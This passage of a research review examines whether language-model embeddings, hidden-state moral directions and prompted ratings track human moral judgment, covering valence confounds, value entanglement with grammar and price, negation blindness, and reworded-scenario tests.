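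The last test used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks people how much they care about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers compared the models' scores with published answers from Germany, the Czech Republic, the United States and China. They first removed words such as "not" and "never" from the questionnaire and reversed the sign of the affected scores, because the models handled negation badly. Some other statements had the wrong sign because they contained strongly negative words, and the researchers rewrote most of these too.

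Even after these changes, no model reproduced the average human pattern in any country. The scores differed between languages, but not in the way the national samples did. The human data limit this comparison, because most participants were educated and left-leaning, and in three of the four countries individuals differed more than the national averages did. Still, the rewriting favored the models, and a score that recorded each community's norms should have reflected some of the differences between countries.

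### Wellbeing in GPT-3 embeddings

A newer embedding model gave a similar result for pleasantness. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and colleagues, 2024) used another part of ETHICS, in which crowdworkers ranked scenarios by how pleasant they would be for a typical American. In one pair, someone eats either an apple or a laundry detergent pod and finds it sour. The researchers embedded the scenarios, found the first principal component, and used the human labels only to decide which end was pleasant and where to set the cutoff.

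With an OpenAI embedding model based on GPT-3, this single component picked the more pleasant scenario in 73.9 per cent of the test pairs. A large version of BERT that Hendrycks and colleagues had trained on the labels reached 74.6 per cent. When Freire and colleagues gave their classifier 300 components, the best accuracy was 81.84 per cent.

The 73.9 per cent comes from one of the best of many combinations of model, prompt and method, so a typical combination would do worse. Freire, Tan and Emmons (2023) reported in an earlier account of the work, *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings*, that the wording of the prompt had a substantial effect, and that a prompt that improved one model's results could worsen another's.

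The researchers describe the result as evidence that embeddings capture information about human wellbeing. That is reasonable, but it leaves open whether embeddings capture moral wrongness. Eating a detergent pod, for example, is unpleasant and unwise but wrongs nobody. If the main direction in the embeddings of a set of everyday scenarios follows pleasantness, a moral score from the same kind of embedding could match many human ratings of wrongness just because wrong acts are usually unpleasant.

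### Prompted ratings

Language models can also rate acts directly, and the correlations are higher. In *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, Dillion, Tandon and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 in 2023 on scenarios from five published psychology papers, ranging from yelling at a server to saving someone from an oncoming car. They showed the model 16 scenarios as examples, then had it rate another 464 on a scale from very immoral to very moral. Its ratings correlated with average human ratings at 0.95. In the one dataset with information on the raters' backgrounds, the correlation was above 0.93 for every gender and age group.

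Dillion and colleagues compare this with the 0.79 that Schramowski and colleagues found, and point out that yes-or-no answers discard the difference in severity between murder and lying. But the two studies used different items and response scales, and GPT-3.5 saw examples first, so the gap of 0.16 can't be attributed simply to asking a model instead of measuring its vectors. Schramowski and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving GPT-3 two examples and then asking it their own survey questions. GPT-3 matched the majority answer in 86.48 per cent of cases, compared with 53.98 per cent for random guessing. They reported this result as an accuracy and the moral direction's result as a correlation, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

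Dillion and colleagues ran checks that they believe show GPT-3.5 had not memorised the published scenarios. They explain its agreement with human ratings by suggesting that moral judgments depend heavily on a few structural features, such as an intentional agent, some damage and a vulnerable victim, which may be easy for a language model to detect. If that is right, prompted ratings are closer to moral judgment than anything the embedding studies have shown. Later researchers tested this explanation by rewording the same scenarios.

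The disagreements between GPT-3.5 and people involved conflicting values. People condemned coaches who root for the opposing team, while GPT-3.5 did not. GPT-3.5 judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. Dillion and colleagues call the correlation an anecdote and warn that a language model can stand in for only one participant, because it reduces many people's views to a single typical opinion.

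### Correlation is not agreement

Because a correlation ignores absolute values, it captures only part of the disagreement between two sets of ratings. For ratings x and y with means m, standard deviations s and correlation r,

average of (x − y)² = (m_x − m_y)² + (s_x − s_y)² + 2 s_x s_y (1 − r)

The average squared difference between human ratings and a model's scores has three parts, which are the difference in average severity, the difference in spread, and the part that the correlation can detect. Suppose people rate three acts −2, 0 and 2, and a model's scores are −4, 0 and 4. The correlation is 1, but the average squared difference is 2.67, all of it from the difference in spread.

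A 2025 study by Matthew Grizzard and colleagues found this problem in practice. They compared ratings of 60 situations from GPT-4o and the version of GPT-3.5 that Dillion and colleagues had used with the average ratings of 940 people, according to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026). *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) describes the study as preregistered and the correlation as almost perfect. Yet the ratings differed clearly in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

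If a model exaggerates consistently, researchers can rescale its prompted ratings to fit a sample of human ones, but rescaling can't restore distinctions that the model never made. One of the models used only nine different scores for the 60 situations and the other used 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. As a result, acts that people saw as very different received identical scores.

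Embedding scores and human ratings use different units, so researchers must fit the scores to human answers before they can tell whether −0.6 is too harsh for eating meat. Schramowski and colleagues divided every score by that of "kill people", which made the two scales look alike but did not make them equivalent. To support a claim of agreement, researchers could fit a line on half of the actions and report the size of the errors on the other half. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on language models from 2020 to 2025 and concluded that evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgments of carefully selected scenarios.

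### The same verdict with different motives

Wu and Dreher asked whether models that match people's verdicts on an act also match their judgments of the motives behind it. They used a published German study built on a story in which a physician learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatments that never happened. The physician either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Two groups of 125 and 742 people had rated the physician's character and motives on a six-point scale. Wu and Dreher collected ratings from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, gpt-oss-120b and a small Llama model, with 200 simulated respondents for each version of the story.

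For moral character, the models' average ratings correlated with those of the smaller human group at 0.90 to 0.95. Each correlation is calculated from only four points, one for each action the physician might take. Four pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers would reach a correlation of 0.90 or higher by chance one time in twenty. The Llama model had a correlation of 0.92 even though it rated staying silent and going to the newspaper almost identically, at 4.09 and 4.08.

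The motives showed a clearer difference. The following changes are from silence to any kind of report.

| Rating | People | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Acting from duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wanting to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Wanting to harm a colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People rated a physician who reported the fraud as more dutiful and somewhat more hostile, but no more helpful, while every model rated the physician as more helpful. People who saw hostility in the physician also thought less of the physician's character, and this link was weaker in four of the five models. Rescaling wouldn't remove these differences, because they concern which motives are associated with an act and how much those motives matter.

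Wu and Dreher did not preregister their analysis, which covers a single scenario and models from 2024 and 2025. The motive and character ratings came from the same response, so they don't show that either people or models infer a motive first and judge character from it. The study does show that a matching verdict can hide large differences between people and models. Researchers could test an embedding score in a similar way by building separate axes for hostility and helpfulness, then checking whether reporting a fraud shifts a text along those axes as it shifts people's ratings.

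## Whether the scores separate moral value from other kinds of good and bad

Valence is the most serious rival explanation for the agreement between moral scores and people's answers, because most wrong acts are also unpleasant.

### Pleasantness as evidence for and against

Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2020), in *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, counted agreement with pleasantness in their score's favor. They wanted to trace how the moral reputation of things such as slavery and democracy changed in English writing between 1800 and 2000, so they used separate word vectors for each decade. They averaged the vectors of virtue words from a published dictionary, did the same for vice words, and computed

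P(virtue) = exp(−distance to virtue average) / [exp(−distance to virtue average) + exp(−distance to vice average)]

A word equally far from both averages scores 0.5. "Slavery" starts near that border in the early 1800s and drifts towards the vice end.

Xie and colleagues checked the score against existing human pleasantness ratings for nearly 14,000 English words, reasoning that morally repulsive ideas should evoke an unpleasant feeling. They did not expect a perfect match, since "dessert" is pleasant without being morally relevant. The correlation was 0.43 for 12,293 words with vectors from Google Books, and 0.38 for 7,141 words with vectors from a smaller American collection.

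A score that measured only pleasantness would have done even better on this check. The correlation of 0.43 doesn't rule out the score as a measure of moral value either, since it amounts to only 18 per cent of shared variance. It would suggest that the score separates moral value from pleasantness only if the score correlated clearly more strongly with moral ratings of the same words. Xie and colleagues did compare the score with moral opinions, but only on eight survey topics, such as abortion.

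Valence also affected an earlier step, when Xie and colleagues chose the words with the most neutral pleasantness ratings as their examples of morally irrelevant words. Their program then distinguished morally relevant seed words from irrelevant ones with 84 per cent accuracy. Some of that accuracy may come from distinguishing emotional words from neutral ones, because the irrelevant set contains no words like "dessert" or "toothache", which are pleasant or unpleasant but not moral.

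### How much agreement could survive

If researchers have pleasantness ratings for the actions they score, they can calculate a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two measures agree once a third has been held constant. With S for the score, M for human moral ratings and V for valence,

partial r = (r_SM − r_SV × r_MV) / √[(1 − r_SV²) × (1 − r_MV²)]

The moral direction of Schramowski and colleagues correlated with the students' answers at 0.78. The surveys did not ask how pleasant the actions were, so the other two values here are assumptions. Suppose the score correlates with valence at 0.80, and the moral answers correlate with valence at 0.85. Then

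partial r = (0.78 − 0.80 × 0.85) / √(0.36 × 0.2775) ≈ 0.32

Controlling for valence could shrink a correlation of 0.78 to about 0.32. This result is sensitive to the assumed correlation between score and valence. It would be 0.49 if that correlation were 0.70, and 0.07 if it were 0.90. A noisy measure of valence also removes too little of valence's influence. If the valence ratings had a reliability of 0.9, correcting for that alone would lower the 0.32 to about 0.10.

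A defender of the scores can reply that morality and valence go together in the world. Cruelty is both wrong and horrible, so a valid moral score ought to correlate with both, and a score unrelated to pleasantness would be suspect. That is right, and it can be made precise. A score that tracks valence only because it tracks morality should correlate with valence at

r_SM × r_MV = 0.78 × 0.85 ≈ 0.66

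The score's moral content can therefore explain a correlation with pleasantness of up to about 0.66. The assumed correlation of 0.80 is higher, which would mean that the score follows pleasantness more closely than its moral content can explain. Conversely, a pure valence score with a correlation of 0.80 with pleasantness should reach only 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68 with the moral answers, and the observed 0.78 is above that. On these invented figures, the score would reflect both moral value and pleasantness.

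A stronger version of the reply draws on the view of some psychologists that people judge an act wrong partly because it makes them feel bad. If so, valence is part of moral judgment, and holding it constant removes part of what the score should measure. The partial correlation would then understate how well the score measures moral judgment. But cases such as the life-saving amputation and the charity-box dinner show that an act's pleasantness does not determine whether it is wrong, and no statistical adjustment can replace testing a score on such cases.

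### Good deeds, good sentences and expensive watches

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, built such items for two other kinds of value, grammatical and economic. They wrote 17 actions, from donating a kidney to attacking a crowded venue, in four versions each, from correct to badly garbled ("I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes"), which gave 68 sentences. For a second set of 68, they placed each action beside background objects at four price levels. For example, the nurse at the kidney donation wears a watch that ranges from a $25 Casio to a Patek Philippe.

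People easily separated morality from grammar in the first set. One group of 67 rated the sentences for morality, another 67 rated them for grammar, and the average ratings correlated at only 0.05. The garbled kidney sentence scored −7.00 for grammar and 8.66 for morality, on scales from −10 to 10.

Cho and colleagues then collected prompted ratings from about 30 language models. In Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, moral ratings correlated with grammar ratings at 0.46 and with economic ratings at 0.73. The model rated the grammar of a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop at −3.77. It rated the grammar of a sentence about spending one's "retirement saving" on clean water for villages at 9.29, despite the missing "s".

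Moral value influences the models' grammar and economic ratings more than grammar and price influence their moral ratings. Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings correlated with human moral ratings at 0.97, with human grammar ratings at 0.06 and with price at 0.00. However, its grammar ratings correlated with human moral ratings at 0.45, and its economic ratings followed morality more closely than price. Other models show the same pattern, though its strength varies a great deal.

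| Model | Grammar ratings with human grammar ratings | Grammar ratings with human moral ratings | Economic ratings with price | Economic ratings with the model's moral ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
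| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 distinguish moral value from other kinds of good and bad about as well as people do. The number of parameters had almost no correlation with the strength of the effect, so model size doesn't explain the difference.

Cho and colleagues suggest that training may put more emphasis on moral value, which would keep other content from affecting moral ratings and also make moral content affect all other ratings. The asymmetry shows that prompted moral ratings don't pick up grammar or price. It doesn't test whether they pick up valence, because morality and pleasantness are practically the same in these 17 actions. When Claude Opus 4.8 rated the original sentences for both, the correlation was 1.00.

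The economic result is also less secure than the grammatical one. Cho and colleagues compared the models with retail prices and collected no human ratings of economic value, so people might show some of the same distortion. The question could also be misread, because funding clean water has "economic value" in an ordinary sense unrelated to the price of the donor's shoes. When Cho and colleagues specified the market price of the object in the sentence, the effect remained significant in only 5 of the 19 models that had shown it. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.01, which looks more like a misunderstood question than a confused representation. The correlation was still 0.59 in Qwen2.5 7B.

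The grammar effect remained in 6 of 11 models after they were given a definition. Asking for step-by-step reasoning removed it from all 11, and left the economic effect in 4 of 19. Most models can evidently separate these values when they work through the question first, whatever causes them to mix the values in a quick answer.

### A grammar axis that measures morality

Distances between text embeddings can't be revised on reflection. Cho and colleagues tested two embedding models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and one from Google's Gemini family, using standard semantic axes. They defined the moral axis with phrases such as "morally virtuous" and "ethically depraved", and the grammar axis with phrases such as "linguistically correct" and "poorly written".

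| Axis | Correlation with human moral ratings | Correlation with human grammar ratings |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, moral | 0.82 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI, grammar | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| Gemini, moral | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Gemini, grammar | 0.59 | −0.09 |

Both grammar axes measure morality much better than they measure grammar. The OpenAI grammar axis shares about 46 per cent of its variance with moral ratings and 2 per cent with grammar ratings, but anyone who validated it by looking at its seed phrases would have called it a grammar score. This is the study's clearest warning for anyone who builds a moral score, because the seed words evidently don't determine what an axis measures.

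One possible explanation is that embedding models place sentences with the same meaning close together, so a few errors barely move a sentence. The axis would then pick up little grammatical information and would reflect some other difference between "correct" and "poorly written", plausibly general goodness. If so, the moral axis might reflect general goodness too. We can't tell from its 0.82, because the items hardly separate moral goodness from other pleasant qualities.

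The Gemini results also weaken the asymmetry. Gemini's moral axis correlates at 0.33 with human grammar ratings, even though the human moral and grammar ratings are almost unrelated, so its moral score is contaminated too. Its economic axis follows morality (0.62) and not price (−0.13), but Cho and colleagues found no such effect in the OpenAI model.

### Inside the models

For open models, Cho and colleagues could also examine hidden states. They built a moral direction from the average hidden states for 48 virtuous and 48 harmful actions. They also built a grammatical direction from correct and incorrect sentences, and an economic direction from expensive and cheap objects. Then they calculated how far each test sentence lay along each direction.

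In layer 21 of Qwen2.5 7B, sentences' positions on the moral and grammatical directions correlated at 0.75. This was the largest correlation among the model's 28 layers, so it overstates the typical one. Grammatical errors made no significant difference to a sentence's moral position, but its moral content affected its grammatical position even more than the errors did. The ratings showed the same asymmetry.

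The correlation between moral and economic positions changed sign within the same model, from 0.37 in an early layer to −0.80 in layer 17. This shouldn't happen if the two directions shared one constant component of "goodness". Cho and colleagues found the same reversal in two other models, which suggests that the directions overlap in different ways at different depths.

The moral direction tracks human ratings of the 464 scenarios used by Dillion and colleagues, but does not track the size of animals, the temperature of American states or the wetness of weather. These controls show that the direction does not simply respond to every scale. They are a weak test of whether it separates moral value from other kinds of good and bad, because few people have strong feelings about an animal's size.

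### Directional ablation

A correlation between two directions doesn't show that one affects the other's ratings. To test that, Cho and colleagues used directional ablation, which changes a model's hidden states along a single direction while it works. If x is a hidden state and d is the moral direction, scaled to length 1, the new hidden state is

x′ = x − α (d · x) d

With α = 1 (single ablation), the component of x along d disappears. If x is (3, 4) and d is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). With α = 2, which Cho and colleagues call double ablation, the component changes sign, giving (−3, 4). Single ablation had no reliable effect on moral ratings, so they used double ablation throughout. Their main intervention therefore reverses the moral information along d rather than deleting it.

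In the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, double ablation of the moral direction lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and human ones from 0.92 to 0.68. The same ablation raised the correlation between its economic ratings and price from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer, and moved its grammar ratings closer to those of people. Ratings of animal size and other neutral properties did not change. Results were similar in two other models.

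This is good evidence that moral information interferes with the other ratings, but it doesn't explain why double ablation helped. If a price rating contained two units of unwanted moral influence, all along d, double ablation would reverse them to minus two, which is just as misleading. The improvement makes sense if one unit lies along d and the other elsewhere in the hidden state. Single ablation would then remove half of the influence, and double ablation would make the two halves cancel. Cho and colleagues mention that morality may have a redundant representation, which fits this account, though they say they are unsure why single ablation failed. If this account is right, a single moral direction captures only part of what the model represents about morality.

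### Warm baths and dead rats

All these results could still reflect how pleasant the scenes are rather than their moral value. To check this, Cho and colleagues wrote 17 scenes with no moral content, from sinking into a hot bath after a cold day to finding a decomposing rat behind a cupboard. They gave each scene the same four levels of grammatical error, and combined similar scenes with the same priced objects. If the models were reacting to pleasantness, the rat should damage their grammar ratings about as much as the abandoned children did.

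Pleasantness mostly didn't predict grammar ratings. In the 11 models with a significant moral effect, it correlated with those ratings at 0.18 on average, compared with 0.37 for morality, and only one of the 11 pleasantness correlations was significant. This is evidence that the grammar effect isn't purely valence. The gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because Cho and colleagues selected these models for their high moral correlations, which favors results that are high partly by chance. The pleasantness scenes may also cover a narrower range, since a dead rat is arguably less upsetting than a massacre.

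In the economic results, pleasantness had a significant effect in 8 of 19 models. In Qwen2.5 7B, it correlated with economic ratings at 0.85, compared with 0.73 for morality. At least in that model, much of the apparent influence of morality on prices could be an effect of pleasantness.

In a second control, which comes closest to the test needed for a moral score, Cho and colleagues paired good acts with bad luck and bad acts with good luck. In one scene, a market trader sells almost nothing all morning, then runs after an old man who has overpaid by twenty. In the other, the trader sells out by noon and keeps the old man's money. Claude Opus 4.8 rated both scenes 5.0 for pleasantness, but rated the first 7.0 for morality and the second 2.8. Across the new sets, the correlation between morality and valence fell from 1.00 to 0.57 for the grammar items and 0.67 for the price items.

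With these items, Qwen2.5 7B's moral and grammar ratings correlated at 0.38, and at 0.30 with valence held constant. The correlations for economic ratings were 0.45 and 0.46. So valence doesn't explain all of the moral influence, even for prices. The valence ratings came from a language model rather than people, so it is uncertain how well the adjustment worked. Cho and colleagues also ruled out the explanation that models just give lower ratings to improbable sentences, since the grammar effect remained at 0.40 when they matched the sentences for predictability.

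The market scenes would be a good test of the Moral Choice Machine or of a moral direction built from verbs. If a score ranked the honest trader above the dishonest one across many such pairs, valence alone could hardly explain the result.

### Telling one moral concern from another

A score might also fail to separate different kinds of moral value. Harming someone and betraying a group are both bad, so a system that registers only pleasantness should have more trouble distinguishing them than one that represents moral concerns.

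In *Morality is Non-Binary*, Park, Liscio and Murukannaiah (2024) looked for such groups in sentence embeddings from SimCSE, an encoder related to Sentence-BERT. They used about 35,000 tweets that people had labelled with the virtues and vices of five moral foundations, such as care and harm or loyalty and betrayal. The tweets formed no recognizable groups in a two-dimensional map of the off-the-shelf embeddings.

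Park and colleagues also clustered words from a moral dictionary. With the off-the-shelf encoder, the words separated best into two clusters, which Park and colleagues connect to the earlier finding of a single line from "do" to "don't". An encoder that separated pleasant words from unpleasant ones would also produce two clusters of virtue and vice words.

They then trained the encoder to bring tweets with the same label together and push tweets with different labels apart. The best number of clusters rose to nine, close to the ten labels, and the tweets formed visible groups, as did tweets the encoder had not seen in training. Training on the same tweets without labels didn't help.

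The contrast is weaker for the words than for the tweets. Park and colleagues measured purity, the share of words that carry the most common label in their cluster. Purity was 0.30 before training, with two clusters, and 0.71 afterwards, with nine, but two clusters can't be pure when there are ten labels. With ten clusters in both cases, purity rose from 0.56 to 0.71. The encoder therefore contained a fair amount of information about moral categories before training, although these categories weren't the most prominent structure.

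The trained encoder grouped tweets partly by subject matter. Care and purity tweets were close together, apparently because both often mention God, especially in messages about Hurricane Sandy. Betrayal and subversion tweets shared the words "Obama" and "protest". These are lexical associations, and a different collection of tweets might have produced different neighbours.

Newer work has found directions for the moral foundations in models' hidden states. The researchers used labelled examples to find these directions but did not train the models on moral labels. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* tested directions for five foundations on Reddit posts that people had labelled and that were not used to find the directions. In all seven base models, which have not been trained as assistants, posts about each foundation scored higher on that foundation's direction than baseline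 posts about social norms.

The separation was modest, ranging from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations even at the most favorable layer for each foundation. If both groups of scores followed bell curves of the same width, a gap of 0.71 would mean that a randomly chosen post about the foundation outscored a randomly chosen baseline post about 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The paper treats the separate directions as support for the view that morality has several distinct parts. Different vocabulary could produce some of the separation between directions, since posts about authority mention bosses and police more often than posts about sanctity do.

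To test whether such directions have anything in common, Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained a simple classifier for each of six moral foundations to tell moral sentences from neutral ones that matched them in length, structure and topic. The direction that best separates the two groups in OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, represents the foundation. The average cosine between the six directions was 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees. Six directions built the same way for sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic had an average cosine of 0.013, so they were nearly at right angles.

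The foundations are therefore distinct but share a component that this varied set of concepts lacks. The choice of neutral sentences strongly affects this comparison. When Reblitz-Richardson contrasted non-moral concepts with one common pool of neutral sentences, their average cosine rose to 0.53, higher than for the moral foundations. Other researchers who use a common pool could easily mistake a shared difference from bland text for a shared moral component.

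Valence could still explain the 0.26. Only one of the six comparison concepts, sentiment, is emotional, and a single emotional direction can't show how much several emotional directions would share. Fear, disgust and grief might have as much in common as care and loyalty do. Reblitz-Richardson describes a test for this, using emotional but non-moral sentences with their own matched neutral versions, but did not run it.

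## What happens when the wording changes

A correlation over a list of actions is consistent with several interpretations of a moral score. Rewording the actions can separate these interpretations because the researcher controls what changes. If the score measures moral judgment, it should stay the same in a paraphrase test, which changes the words but not the meaning, and change in a meaning-change test, which keeps most of the words.

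| Reading of the score | Paraphrase test | Meaning-change test |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical association | moves if the new words keep different company | moves only as the swapped words' own associations dictate |
| Valence | stays if the scene is equally pleasant | moves if the scene becomes more or less pleasant |
| Norm knowledge | stays | moves if the community treats the two acts differently |
| Moral judgment | stays | moves with intention, justification or victim, even where no recorded norm applies |

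A score has to pass both tests, holding steady when only the wording changes and moving when the meaning changes. A program that gave every text the same number would pass every paraphrase test, and the scores from a program that produced random numbers would often move when the meaning changed. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) sets the same two requirements for AI agents, whose verdicts should stay the same while the morally relevant features of a situation do and respond when those features change.

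The direction and size of the change in score also matter. Swapping a neutral word for an ugly one will lower almost any score, whatever it measures. A minimal pair is two texts that differ in a few words, chosen so that one feature changes. The most useful pairs are those where the score should move one way if it measures word association and the opposite way if it measures moral judgment.

### Why opposites lie close together in embeddings

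An encoder that learns from contexts gets little signal to separate opposites. People write "honest" and "dishonest" about the same witnesses and politicians, and adding "not" to a sentence leaves its topic and nearly all its words unchanged. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) attribute the high cosine similarity between "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" to the distributional hypothesis behind such encoders.

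*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares a sentence with its paraphrase and its negation. People rated "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" as almost equivalent, at 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. One widely used embedding model gave the two sentences a cosine similarity of 0.82, but gave the first sentence and its negation 0.94. The negation was closer than the paraphrase in eight of the nine models Cao tried on this example, and the two tied in the ninth.

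This single example makes the models look worse than they are. Cao also negated sentences from a large benchmark of sentence pairs. Where people had rated the two original sentences as very similar (0.8 or above), the embeddings placed a sentence closer to its paraphrase than to its negation in 77.25 per cent of cases. For looser paraphrases, rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the negation was closer slightly more than half the time. Cao concludes that the models give topic more weight than negation. That works well for a search engine, since someone who asks whether polar bear DNA fights obesity also wants the pages that deny it, but it works badly for a moral score.

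*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) tested other changes of meaning. Its program turns a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, edits the graph and writes a new sentence from it. For example, "The snake bites the tiger" becomes "The tiger bites the snake". The study ran 29 embedding models and counted an error whenever one placed the original at least as close to the altered sentence as to a true paraphrase. Guessing would be wrong about half the time.

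| Edit | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Replacing a word with its opposite | 30.96% |
| Adding or removing a negation | 29.17% |
| Swapping who does what to whom | 20.84% |
| Leaving out a detail | 10.33% |
| Replacing a word with a more general one | 8.69% |

Two annotators checked 200 of the altered sentences and agreed that the meaning had changed in nearly all of them, so faulty sentences can't explain these rates. The models did worse when the true paraphrase shared few words with the original, as we would expect if word overlap drives much of the similarity. The errors on swapped roles matter most, because a moral judgment depends on who harmed whom. Still, the error rate was 21 per cent, so the models usually detected the swap.

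These studies compare whole vectors, while a moral score uses only one direction. If two embeddings u₁ and u₂ have length 1, the difference between their scores along any direction of length 1 can be at most

|u₁ − u₂| = √(2 − 2 × cos(u₁, u₂))

With a cosine of 0.94, the limit on the difference between two scores is about 0.35. That is more than enough for a reversal, since smiling and harming are only 0.107 apart on the Moral Choice Machine's 2020 scale. A sentence can therefore lie close to its negation and still receive a quite different moral score if the small difference between them lies along the moral direction. High similarity is a reason to test a score on negated sentences, but it doesn't determine how well the score will handle them.

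### Training that repairs negation

Truong and colleagues trained an encoder called MPNet to place each sentence near a hedged version of it and far from a negated one. To make the training data, they had GPT-3.5 write four negated versions of each of some 50,000 sentences, using different grammatical forms, and two hedged versions with words such as "reportedly". After filtering, they had 248,000 sets of three sentences, each with an original, a hedged version and a negated one.

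| "Global warming is real" compared with | MPNet before | MPNet after |
|---|---|---|
| "Global warming is a hoax" | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| "There is no doubt that global warming is real" | 0.78 | 0.85 |

Before training, the denial was closer than the emphatic agreement. Training raised the average score on four negation benchmarks from 32 to 54, but lowered the average on 56 general tasks from 58.8 to 57.1 and the average on retrieval tasks from 43.1 to 35.8. Truong and colleagues also saw a large improvement in sentiment classification, so the training may have made the encoder more sensitive to both wrongness and pleasantness. Anyone who built a moral score on the trained encoder would need to check again which of the two it measured.

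Cao reports significant improvements from keeping the encoder unchanged and giving more weight to the numbers in each vector that best distinguish paraphrases from negations in a training set. The method is based on the assumption that embeddings already contain information about negation and that ordinary cosine similarity obscures it. If that is right, a well-chosen direction could recover the information without retraining.

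The weakness also affects research that uses embeddings only as a check. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) uses rewritten moral dilemmas to test whether language models' answers depend on context. To confirm that the rewritten dilemmas kept their meaning, it reports an average similarity of 0.90 to the originals, with a spread of 0.08, against 0.27 for random pairs. These scores come from the unrepaired MPNet, which gave a claim and its denial a similarity of 0.81. The check shows that the rewritten dilemmas kept their topic, but some may still have reversed a morally important detail.

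### The two answers of the Moral Choice Machine

The Moral Choice Machine's two answers differ only in the words "yes", "no" and "not", and embeddings represent this kind of difference weakly. None of the negation studies tested this pair of answers, so what follows is inference.

If the two answers have a cosine similarity of 0.94, the line from "no" to "yes" is only 0.35 long, and no question can score above 0.35 or below −0.35. The short length alone does not change the ranking of actions, but the meaning of the scores depends on which differences between the answers the line captures. The scores may partly reflect approval if the encoder has learned that one answer endorses an act and the other rejects it, but they measure valence if "yes" mainly adds a friendly tone and "no" an unfriendly one.

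Negating the question is a harder test. "Should I kill people?" and "Should I not kill people?" should get opposite answers. If these questions also have a cosine of 0.94, their scores can differ by at most 0.35 × 0.35, or about 0.12. They would reach that limit only if "not" shifted the question's embedding exactly along the line between the answers. In a space of 512 dimensions, a shift in a random direction typically has only about 1/√512, or 4 per cent, of its length along any given line. If "not" caused such a shift, the scores would differ by about 0.005, and the score for killing people, −0.047, would stay on the bad side with or without "not".

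The real figure presumably lies between these extremes, and anyone with the encoder could measure it. The multilingual study of moral directions had to remove "not" and "never" from a questionnaire before scoring it, which gives some reason for pessimism.

### Thirty reworded scenarios

Prompted ratings come from models that process a whole sentence before answering, so they might do better. Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's ratings closely matched people's. This may be because the model detects features such as intention and harm, or only because it recognises familiar descriptions of good and bad deeds.

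In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) designed a test to distinguish moral judgment from word association. They took 30 of the scenarios that Dillion and colleagues had used and rewrote them in a common form with "Person X" as the agent. They also wrote a second version of each that kept most of the words but changed the meaning, sometimes by altering one letter. They recruited 400 Americans online and kept the 374 who passed an attention check. Each participant rated either the original or the reworded set, from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical).

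GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur rated both sets ten times. Centaur is a version of Llama that other researchers had trained on about ten million responses from psychology experiments. The following items show how people and GPT-4o-mini responded.

| What Person X did, original / reworded | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard to shame him / to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
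| Campaigned to free wrongfully / rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Found a briefcase and looked for its owner / its key | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
| Took a shortcut / ran on a marathon course to win | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
| Set traps to kill stray cats / rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

Across all 30 items, people's average ratings moved by 2.20 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. The other models fell in between.

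| Rater | Average shift | Original with reworded ratings | Agreement with people, original items | Agreement with people, reworded items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | 0.54 | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Centaur | 1.25 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the reworded items correlate at 0.53 with people's, which is about what a model would get by ignoring the changes. People's ratings of the two versions correlate at 0.54, so a rater who matched people on the originals and then repeated the same answers would agree with them about that well on the reworded items. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the *original* items correlate at 0.52 with people's ratings of the reworded ones.

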